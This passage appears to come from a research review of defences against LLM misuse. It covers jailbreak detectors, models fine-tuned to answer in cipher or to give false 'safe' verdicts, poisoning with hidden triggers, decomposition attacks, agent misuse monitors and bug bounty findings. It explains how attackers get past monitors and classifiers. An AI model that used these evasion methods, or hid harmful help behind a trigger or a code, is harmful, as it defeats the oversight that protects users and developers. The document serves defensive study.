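Specialised jailbreak detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. It is debatable how much these errors matter, because few honest users would put a question about pancakes inside a jailbreak. A company might reasonably send anything of that form for review, but blocking it would be harder to justify because novelists and game designers also write elaborate fictional prompts.

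Newer models do not seem to be much better than their predecessors at catching jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7% of attacks, compared with 76.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it wrongly flagged far fewer harmless requests (14.4% against 25.6%). GPT-5.4 caught slightly fewer attacks than GPT-5.2. Waibl and colleagues ran each test only once, so the small differences may mean little. Larger models are sometimes better at catching attacks, since gpt-oss-120b caught far more than gpt-oss-20b, which caught 67.3%.

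In the second result, the typical general model caught only 10% of requests drawn as pictures made of text characters, and 17 of the 19 systems tested caught fewer than half. Waibl and colleagues tested detection only on the requests and did not check whether the jailbreaks worked on any model. A guarded model has to read the picture to give a harmful answer, and if it can, it may well reply in plain text, which an output-side monitor could judge like any other answer.

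Specialised classifiers can outperform models with greater general ability. In the held-out test by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more attacks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with written instructions, even when those instructions included 32 examples. The commercial detectors may have performed poorly because of what they learned from their training data, not because they were specialised.

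Monitors can also rely on surface features without anybody noticing. In an early run of the follow-up benchmark, a small Mistral model caught 97% of the harmful requests, more than any other system. The researchers became suspicious because another Mistral model had written 380 of the test prompts. When they reworded those prompts in a different style, keeping the meaning, the small model's score fell to 94% while the other systems' scores barely moved. Three points across 1,100 harmful prompts is about 33 extra misses, or roughly 9% of the reworded prompts. The monitor had apparently been relying on the other Mistral model's writing style.

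### How the signals rank

Surface features, such as improbable strings, odd spellings and familiar jailbreak templates, are the least durable signal. An attacker can drop them all, because a fluent request can work just as well. Checks for these features are easy to run and still useful against people who copy old attacks, but a developer shouldn't expect them to catch anything new.

Stated intent survives rewording much better, provided the monitor is capable enough to understand the request. In Anthropic's bug bounty, none of the successful attacks used well-known jailbreaks that leave the harmful aim in plain view. Many successful attackers reworded their question to sound innocent. This signal is weak against attackers who hide their purpose, although hiding it may leave them without some of the detail they need.

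A user can hide her intent more easily than her topic. The rival baker can claim to be writing a school project, but she still has to mention the cake, unless she disguises the whole request as CodeChameleon does. Topic is still a poor reason to block anyone, because the harmless prompts in the study by Xin and colleagues share their topics with the harmful ones, and a monitor that judged by topic alone would flag both. Topic is better suited to the first stage of a cascade.

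The answer's content is the best single signal for detecting disguised requests. The evidence for this is fairly good, because two different filters showed the same large advantage on CodeChameleon, and Anthropic's output classifiers handled unfamiliar requests well. But the request was the better signal against persuasion and gradual escalation in Xin and colleagues' tests, so a developer who monitors only answers would miss some of the attacks that are easiest to catch.

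Checking the request and answer together should therefore be the first choice, though the experimental evidence for it is weaker than the argument. Of the successful TAP attacks, checking both the request and the answer caught 92%, while checking only the better of the two caught 88%. But that result combined two separate checks, one that read only the request and one that read only the answer, so it doesn't show how well a classifier that reads the whole exchange would detect new attacks. The clearest reason to prefer such a classifier is still that harmful answers can be disguised, as in the paint-mixing guide.

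## What fails when the model itself is subverted

A monitor that reads answers depends on those answers to show what the model is doing. An attacker who has subverted the model can make its answers hide this, for example by having it write answers that only she can understand.

An attacker can subvert a model with a prompt, which affects only her own conversation. She can also fine-tune it through a developer's service, which gives her an altered copy to use as often as she likes. Or she can plant documents in its training data, so that the model everyone uses behaves normally until a message contains a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase.

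| Monitor | Prompted to disguise its answers | Fine-tuned by the attacker | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | Can miss a well-hidden request | Fails if the model has learned a private code | Can catch an openly harmful request, but may not notice the trigger |
| Answer only | Fails if only the request explains the disguise | Fails if the model has learned to disguise its answers | Works if the answer is in plain language |
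| Request and answer | Can use the explanation in the request | Fails if the explanation was only in the training data | Works if either is in plain language |
| Probe | Should work, because the model has to understand the request | Did well in tests, but training can change the activations | Uncertain, because a trigger can make a harmful request look harmless internally |
| Self-assessment | Can work, but the prompt may also persuade the model to excuse its answer | The attacker can train the model to give false verdicts | The trigger can switch the verdict to "safe" |

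A deeper change to the model isn't always harder to detect. If a trigger only stops the bakery's assistant from refusing, the rival gets the honey cake recipe in plain English, and an ordinary output-side monitor can catch it. The monitor fails if the assistant has also learned to disguise the recipe.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising an answer usually makes it worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. Both disguises could be understood without the request, so a disguise that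 needs the request, like the paint-mixing guide, might lower the score by more or less.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the loss as

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions that the model gets right without the refusal training or the jailbreak, and J is the share of correct answers among those the jailbroken model gives. Refusals don't count towards J. By this formula, the two attacks on Claude Opus 4 had taxes of 56% and 34%.

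Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, then measured how much accuracy the models lost when eight kinds of jailbreak were used to get answers. This loss, called the jailbreak tax, reached 92% for some attacks and was close to zero for others. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, two attacks got an answer over 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26% under the attacks tested.

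The largest losses came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the request. Some of that loss may come from changes to the question. For example, if the rewrite drops a number from a maths problem, even a perfect model will get it wrong.

Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%.

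Nikolić and colleagues found no such improvement from small to large Llama models. Both results could be right, because most of the jailbreaks in the newer study used codes, which stronger models are better at reading, but a stronger model can't restore information that a rewritten question has lost.

The tax was higher on tasks that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly required recall. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Small losses can add up over a long task. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten about 60% of the time. If it loses 7.7% of its accuracy on each step, that falls to about 27%.

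### Why the average is misleading

An attacker can choose the attack that reduces the model's performance least. If nine attacks each reduce performance by 35% and a tenth reduces it by 2%, the average reduction is about 32%, but anyone who knows all ten can use the tenth. This is why Cunningham and colleagues worried about the gap between 32.3% and 49%. If two similar attacks can differ so much, somebody can probably find a third that reduces performance less than either.

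A jailbreak that preserves the model's performance is useful to an attacker only if it also gets past the monitor, and most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's classifier. Some complex codes did so more often, but reduced the model's performance by about a third. One automated attack, however, evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced performance by less than 5%, and by only 2% on Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. The evasion rates are rough because Zhu and colleagues used only 25 harmful prompts, but this one attack is enough to make the average performance loss across jailbreaks a poor measure of safety.

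Zhu and colleagues think this attack adds text that misleads the classifier but doesn't change how the model answers. If so, the attack doesn't subvert the model, and an output-side monitor might still catch the answer.

The attacker also cares more about how good the answer is than about how much the jailbreak degraded it. On all five benchmarks, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning did better on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak. An attacker could therefore get better help by jailbreaking the stronger model than by using the weaker one, even if the weaker one had no safeguards.

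Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. Timm, Struppek and colleagues agree in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI. They recommend also monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, which may reveal harmful help even when the visible answer is in code. Users may have less control over the reasoning, because developers don't have to train the model to follow users' style instructions there. Monitoring the reasoning only works if the model reasons in text that a monitor can understand.

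### When the attacker trains the model

Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads example questions and answers, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. A company might use this to teach the model its house style or to improve the model's knowledge of proteins. However, the customer also gains some control over what the copy refuses and how it writes.

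According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have produced fine-tuned models whose harmful answers pass output checks, even after the developer has screened the training data and tested the model.

This is a serious problem for exchange classifiers too. If the assistant had learned in training what the paint colours mean, the rival could ask how to mix the paint, and both the question and the answer would be only about paint.

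Fine-tuning may also do little damage to the model's answers. It was one of the attacks that hardly degraded them in the experiments of Nikolić and colleagues, although they used it only to remove refusals, not to teach a disguise. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) found that the gap between reasoning in plain text and reasoning in cipher shrinks as models get larger, so a learned disguise will probably degrade answers less as models improve. Attackers still need an account, which the developer can close, and must submit training data, which the developer can inspect.

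Attackers can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and use it without anyone else monitoring what they do. Developers can try to make such models resistant to harmful fine-tuning before release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these defences on four models by continuing the harmful training for longer. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The defences mostly delayed the increase in harmfulness, although one kept it low on one model, and some attacks made the model less capable.

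### Checking a tuned model before release

A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect both the training data and the resulting model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that does this inspection. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run safety tests and write code. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

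The agent was tested on eight kinds of attack that ordinary content filters on the training data could not detect, and on five harmless fine-tuned models. The table shows how often it caught the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All its tools | 56.2% |

Standard safety tests miss many attacks because the model misbehaves only when a request is phrased in the way it was trained to respond to. The agent did better because it could study the training data, guess what the attacker had planned and test that guess.

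The 1% is very uncertain, since it comes from one wrong verdict in 100 audits of just five harmless models. The true rate could easily be several times higher. Some of the high scores for harmless models were also partly justified, because innocent fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. For example, a model fine-tuned on a less widely used language sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

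A detection rate of 56.2% is too low to rely on if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker who submitted five would get at least one through about 94% of the time. If the developer banned the attacker at the first detection, that chance would fall to about 44%. False alarms are easier to handle when monitoring fine-tuning jobs than when monitoring chats, because there are far fewer jobs. With 10,000 harmless jobs and a 1% false-alarm rate, a human team would have 100 jobs to review.

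Repeating the audit also helps. When another agent reviewed ten audits before giving its own verdict, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

### Monitors the attacker cannot train

The developer can also monitor the tuned model in use. A separate classifier is safer than the model's own judgement because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, someone who fine-tunes the model can't alter the classifier. But the classifier may not recognise what the model has learned.

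Youstra and colleagues compared four monitors on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to answer harmful requests in code. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across the seven codes they used.

| Monitor | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% |
| A separate Claude model, told to look for codes | 45.8% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned model, judging the request itself | 87.4% | 99.9% |
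| A probe on the fine-tuned model | 96.8% | 100% |

The fine-tuned model did better than the separate Claude model on the hardest codes, probably because it had learned to read them. This advantage of self-assessment may disappear if a model is trained to lie about what it reads. Nobody had trained these models to do that, but Youstra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose training data that would.

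Some of the models built in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) classify harmful requests as "unsafe" until a trigger appears, then classify them as "safe". A developer could ask the original, unmodified model for a verdict instead, but that model wouldn't know the code. The same training can both give a model the knowledge it needs for self-assessment and make its verdict untrustworthy.

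The probe is harder to corrupt because the attacker can't change its weights, but she can still change the activations it reads. Youstra and colleagues did not test attackers who were trying to fool the probe. They also trained it on several fine-tuned models, some of which used codes. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes, and adding one family of codes to its training data improved it greatly.

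Some evidence suggests the signal would be hard to erase. Youstra and colleagues removed the pattern of activations that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and found that the new probe still worked. They could repeat this about 100 times before detection got noticeably worse. An attacker might therefore have to hide a great deal to defeat every possible probe, but she only has to defeat the one the developer uses.

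*Beyond Training* argues that monitoring and filtering both fail against someone who can fine-tune the model, and that the solution is to verify which model is running. Verification would help a regulator who suspects a company of secretly replacing an approved model. It would be less useful to a developer that runs its own fine-tuning service, because the developer already knows which copy it is running and still has to find out what that copy has learned.

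### How little poison it takes

An attacker can plant a hidden trigger in a model without access to a fine-tuning service, because developers train models on text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

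In these experiments, the trigger only made the models write gibberish, which is much less useful to an attacker than help with a weapon. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The models still refused without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test could miss the problem. The results are worrying, but they don't show that 250 web pages could make one of today's much larger models help with weapons after its later safety training.

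Poisoned documents are so rare that, as in chat monitoring, most of what a filter flags would be harmless. But if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the training data, a developer could discard everything it flagged with little loss. The filter might not have to catch every poisoned document. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so removing 150 of the 250 could have been enough to stop it. An attacker who expected filtering could plant more, however.

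### Catching a trigger

It is unclear how well probes work against triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 analysis of hidden threats in AI agents, reports that probes needed no information about the trigger to detect when deliberately built test models were about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where 100% is perfect separation.

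*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger can make a harmful request look much like a harmless one in the model's activations. A probe for harmful requests could then miss it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) raises a related concern about monitors that flag unusual activations. Triggers learned early in training may work through the model's normal circuits, leaving little for such monitors to flag. High scores on test models may therefore not carry over to a model poisoned in a real attack.

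Developers can also search for the trigger before release. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 poisoned models to test search methods. Automated searches for text that makes a model misbehave kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead of the trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one by one and found the trigger whenever the attack was effective.

Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the list, which makes that success less impressive. The method also tested each candidate fragment on about 150 prompts, which required roughly 3.6 million answers per model. Testing every pair of fragments would require about 86 billion answers. A more practical finding is that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, so a developer might notice a problem without finding the trigger.

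Other searches use the model's internal signals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that ranked prompts related to the trigger as clear outliers in all eight poisoned models tested. However, the prompts it examined included some on the trigger's subject, and a developer may not know which subjects to include.

A developer can wait for the trigger to appear in use instead of searching for it. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares the guarded model with a second, clean model as the guarded model writes. If somebody asks the bakery's assistant about opening hours, both models should assign similar probabilities to the words of the answer. If a trigger makes the assistant recite the recipe, the clean model should assign those words a very low probability, and the system can raise an alarm. This could work even if the trigger looks ordinary.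 However, the second model must be clean, which is hard to guarantee if both models learned from the same web pages.

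## Harm that no single answer shows

An attacker may be able to get what she wants by asking ordinary questions over time, without subverting the model or disguising anything. The rival baker could ask roughly how much honey is in a slice, explaining that she is diabetic. A few days later she could ask which flour the bakery uses, and a week after that what oven temperature suits a honey cake. The bakery gets questions like these every day, and each answer reveals too little to give a monitor good reason to stop it, but with enough answers she can write down the recipe.

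Researchers use "decomposition" to mean splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. It never has to end with an openly harmful request, unlike gradual persuasion such as Crescendo, which usually does.

### Harmless answers, harmful sum

The attacker can also leave the harmful part of the task to another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks combine something difficult but harmless with something easy but harmful. A capable model with good safeguards will do the first part, and a weaker model without them will do the second.

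In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B then added the flaw. Across 300 tasks, this succeeded 43% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Llama 2 alone succeeded about 3% of the time, even when it split the task into steps, and Opus alone never did. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, a weak model that could already do some of the work. Its success rate rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus.

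These models are long out of date, and GPT-4 can't replace a security expert. But the experiment shows a problem that a better output-side monitor can't fix. Opus wrote secure code, so a monitor would have been wrong to flag its answer, and the harmful program existed only on the attacker's side.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, conclude that developers should measure how much an answer helps someone infer forbidden information, instead of asking whether the answer itself is dangerous. Information theory has a natural unit for this. If an answer narrows N equally likely possibilities down to M, it leaks

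log₂(N / M)

bits. Suppose the recipe has five quantities and the rival can think of 16 plausible values for each. That makes 16⁵ (about a million) possible recipes, so she needs 20 bits. At one bit per yes-or-no answer, 20 well-chosen questions could be enough.

The bakery could limit how many bits of information each customer gets, but a diabetic customer with an honest question about the honey would use up the same allowance. Glukhov, Han and colleagues accept that proper defences will make a model less useful to honest users. Counting bits is also much harder for a weapon than for a recipe, because nobody can list all the possibilities or know what the attacker has already worked out.

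More recent models are still vulnerable. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that an attacker would need a strong model to answer. Existing tests were unsuitable, partly because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in a leading one without refusing. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and several strong models answered the same way, which left only 50 biology questions. The table shows how often attackers got the right answer.

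| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had the largest advantage against GPT-5, the model that refused most. GPT-5 refused nearly all the original questions but answered about 48% of the pieces. Against models that were easier to jailbreak, decomposition was no better than a good jailbreak. Decomposition also lowered accuracy on harmless questions that the model would have answered anyway, a loss much like the jailbreak tax.

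The questions were multiple choice, so some of the right answers were lucky guesses, and making a weapon takes much more than answering a hard biology question. The comparison between attacks is more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Judging the user instead of the message

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could recognise the pieces. They report the AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3, given one request at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposed questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The test was hard because the harmless examples were also pieces of technical questions.

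A signal this weak can still be useful if the monitor can add it up over many requests. If each suspicious question is r times as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent user, then after n of them

odds of an attacker = starting odds × rⁿ.

Suppose 20 in a million customers are after the recipe, and r is 1.5. After one question about quantities, the probability that a customer is an attacker is 0.003%. After 20 questions it is about 6%, and after 30 it is about 79%. The last two figures are too high because the calculation treats every question as independent evidence, when a keen home baker might easily ask 30 questions about quantities.

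An attacker can also hide the harmful pieces among harmless requests. Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that reads a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked when half the requests were harmful, but failed when enough harmless requests pushed the harmful ones past that limit.

The better defence scores every request separately and keeps the user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old they are. A language model then reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system refuses that user's later requests. Keeping this record raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the specially trained Llama Guard. The larger model was apparently much better at recognising what the requests had in common.

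Diluting the harmful requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably. Even without dilution, an AUC of 0.86 means a randomly chosen innocent user looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen attacker about one time in seven. Because attackers are so rare, the score is better suited to choosing accounts for human review than to blocking them.

The method also needs a stable account to attach the record to. A person who uses several accounts splits the evidence between them, and if those accounts are with different companies, no company has all of it. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the developer of the strong model would have had a record of only the harmless part of the work.

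### When the answer is an action

The answers discussed so far have been text, which does no harm until somebody uses it, but an agent's action can do harm before anybody reviews it.

Context also matters more. Suppose the bakery lets its assistant send emails. Sending the honey cake recipe to the printer of the bakery's cookbook is legitimate, but sending it to the rival is a leak. The emails differ only in the address, so a monitor can tell them apart only if it has the printer's address. Likewise, a company may ask an agent to break into the company's own systems to find weaknesses, using the same commands a thief would.

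*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors flag an agent's misuse in time. Its "harm window" opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one of the roughly 6,200 simulated transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 is too late because the data has already been sent, while a flag at message 1 interrupts the agent before it has done anything wrong.

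The benchmark covers decomposition and prompt injection, in which an email or web page that the agent reads contains hidden instructions. The user is innocent in a prompt injection, so checking the user's request does not help.

Most of the monitors are sequential, meaning they rescore the conversation as it goes on. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using sequential monitors to detect decomposition, with prompts to judge whether the requests add up to a harmful goal. When Pramod and colleagues retested two of those prompts, they got AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96 on decomposition but only 0.51 and 0.59 on prompt injection. The next table compares four other monitors, all using the open model Gemma 4. The middle columns show results when each monitor can flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

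| What the monitor judges | AUC, decomposition | Decomposition attacks flagged | First flag in the harm window | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, from the current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| The purpose of all the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The agent's action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Suspicious passages that a model has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

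The 0.52 arose because the harmless transcripts in the prompt injection test contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent had refused to follow them. A monitor that judged the content of the conversation therefore saw little difference between the two, while one that judged what the agent did could separate them almost perfectly. This is some of the best evidence for judging the model's side of an exchange, at least when the model can take actions.

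The decomposition scores are far higher than those of Brown and colleagues, probably because the attacks were easier to spot. Even the monitor that read a single message flagged 78% of them. An agent that sends a phishing email has done something plainly harmful, even if the earlier requests were innocent, whereas none of the rival's questions about honey and flour is plainly harmful.

The monitors' timing was poor. Their first flag fell inside the window in at most half of the decomposition attacks, and almost all the others came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm. Pramod and colleagues count these early flags as failures, which seems harsh, since the same monitors left at least 90% of harmless transcripts unflagged. An early flag usually meant that the conversation was heading toward harm. But a developer who acted on it would be stopping someone for steps that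 might still have been innocent. The exact point where harm begins is also hard to identify. When two models labelled it in 40 transcripts, their labels matched only 67.5% of the time.

More worryingly, on most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent had declined the first harmful step, even though there was nothing left to stop.

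None of these monitors is ready to interrupt agents automatically. Flagging 10% of harmless transcripts would mean 100,000 interruptions for every million harmless transcripts, and the simulated attackers weren't trying to evade the monitor.

### Attackers who work across sessions

Real attackers now use agents to split up the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, labelled GTG-10007, that targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work of exploring and exploiting networks among many subagents in parallel. The group also saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each new conversation could continue the work of an earlier one.

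A monitor that read only one subagent's conversation might have detected only someone testing security software in a laboratory, as security researchers do. Two of the operators were computing students, and one had been an intern at a security company. The wider pattern was much less ambiguous, because the group also took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency.

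Anthropic banned the accounts, but its description of the case doesn't identify the signal that exposed the group. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators get leads from detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers spread their work across sessions, but it doesn't show that any particular monitor can catch them. The same is true of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through both automated safeguards and investigations.

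A second case in the threat report shows how review by account can fail. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties and media using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use Claude. The attacker's tool switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including records of people's political opinions.

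Each stolen key came with a real customer's history of harmless requests, which diluted the evidence much as the filler requests did in the tests by Brown and colleagues. A sudden change in how a customer uses the model might still reveal the theft, but only if the monitor has a record of that customer's normal use.

### Linking requests without handing over the data

Keeping such a record conflicts with zero data retention, under which the developer deletes business customers' prompts and answers right after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping conversations with them for 30 days. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models on those terms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that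 shows up only across many requests.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt at a compromise. The company announced it in September and had opened a public beta by late November, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports. It works like this:

1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
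2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or signs of stolen credentials.
3. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates, using the conversations in its own storage.

Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't train on them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead.

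This arrangement works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals the bakery's key, or the bakery's own agent starts breaking into other companies' systems, the bakery will want to know and can check the details. The arrangement works much less well when the customer is dishonest, because the alert goes to the people misusing the model. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which should keep out most front companies, but not a manager who is involved in the misuse.

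OpenAI divides the work differently in a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. This deals better with dishonest customers, but it also means that OpenAI may restrict an account without having read anything the customer wrote.

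Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so we can't tell how well these systems work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also doesn't give the length of the rolling window, and the system could lose the earliest evidence of an attack that lasts longer than the window. It is also unclear how either system would connect pieces of a task that an attacker sent through several unrelated customers, each with its own storage and keys.

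### What linking costs honest users

Linking conversations can expose harm that separate ones don't show, but the main objection is that it also reveals more about other customers. The record that exposes the rival baker could also show that another customer asked about sugar in March, insulin in April and food safety in pregnancy in June. She might not mind a monitor reading any one of those questions, but she might object to it reading them together. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and their refusal test shows that it would often flag exchanges that needed no intervention.

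Storing less data reduces the loss of privacy. Under the June policy, Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read them, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. But some of the attacks that worry Anthropic most take weeks or months, so a 30-day limit also protects some attackers. Keeping only each user's 30 most suspicious requests would cover a longer period with far less data, but those may also be the requests that an honest user would least like a stranger to read.

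The protection is also uneven. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, large companies negotiated a system under which Anthropic doesn't hold their conversations, while the 30-day policy still applies to other subscribers who use the most capable models. Even for companies that qualify, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several features that the arrangement doesn't cover, including stored files and some tools that run code on Anthropic's servers.

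Customers also have to trust that the software reading their conversations does only what the developer promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes technical guarantees. Confidential computing runs a program in protected memory that the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running. Tetali lists appeals as an unsolved problem. If a monitor wrongly flags the customer with an allergy, nobody at the developer can read her questions and correct the mistake unless the bakery agrees to share them.

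## What red-teaming and deployment have shown

Most of the tests described so far used recorded or automated attacks. People can be harder to stop because they learn how a monitor reacts and change their approach. Developers therefore pay red-teamers to attack their systems, and learn more after launch from real attacks and customer complaints.

### The first large bounty

Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications for their bug bounty and invited 405 people, from university professors to motivated newcomers. Participants had to find one strategy that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while one classifier checked requests and another checked answers. About 183 people were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000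 per report, depending on how many questions the model answered.

No participant got answers to all ten questions. Of the 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When the answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report contained more than five, and the best participant had six across all their reports.

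Anthropic describes this as over 3,000 hours of work, the cautious end of an estimate that ranges from about 3,200 to 7,400 hours, with a mean of 4,720. The estimate may still be too high because it relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves.

The result also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. If all ten questions had been as easy as that one, someone might well have found a universal jailbreak.

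The best attacks mostly exploited the grading, by rewording questions to be innocent or eliciting very long answers. If the rival baker asked for everything about baking with honey, a 5,000-word answer would probably mention flour, honey and an oven temperature, but it wouldn't be the bakery's recipe. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

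That is plausible, but it also limits what the bounty can show. Participants were paid for points, and an answer counted in full once it was half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. Someone who wanted the information itself would have kept going. On the other hand, participants had advantages that a real attacker lacks. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could see which of their answers had passed and then try again.

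The paper also estimates how the safeguards would affect someone following a process with many steps. It treats the best participant's six out of ten as a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. On that assumption, an attacker who needed ten detailed answers would get them all about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). This estimate is probably too low for a real attacker, who could retry a failed question or look for the answer elsewhere.

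### What the first deployable system cost

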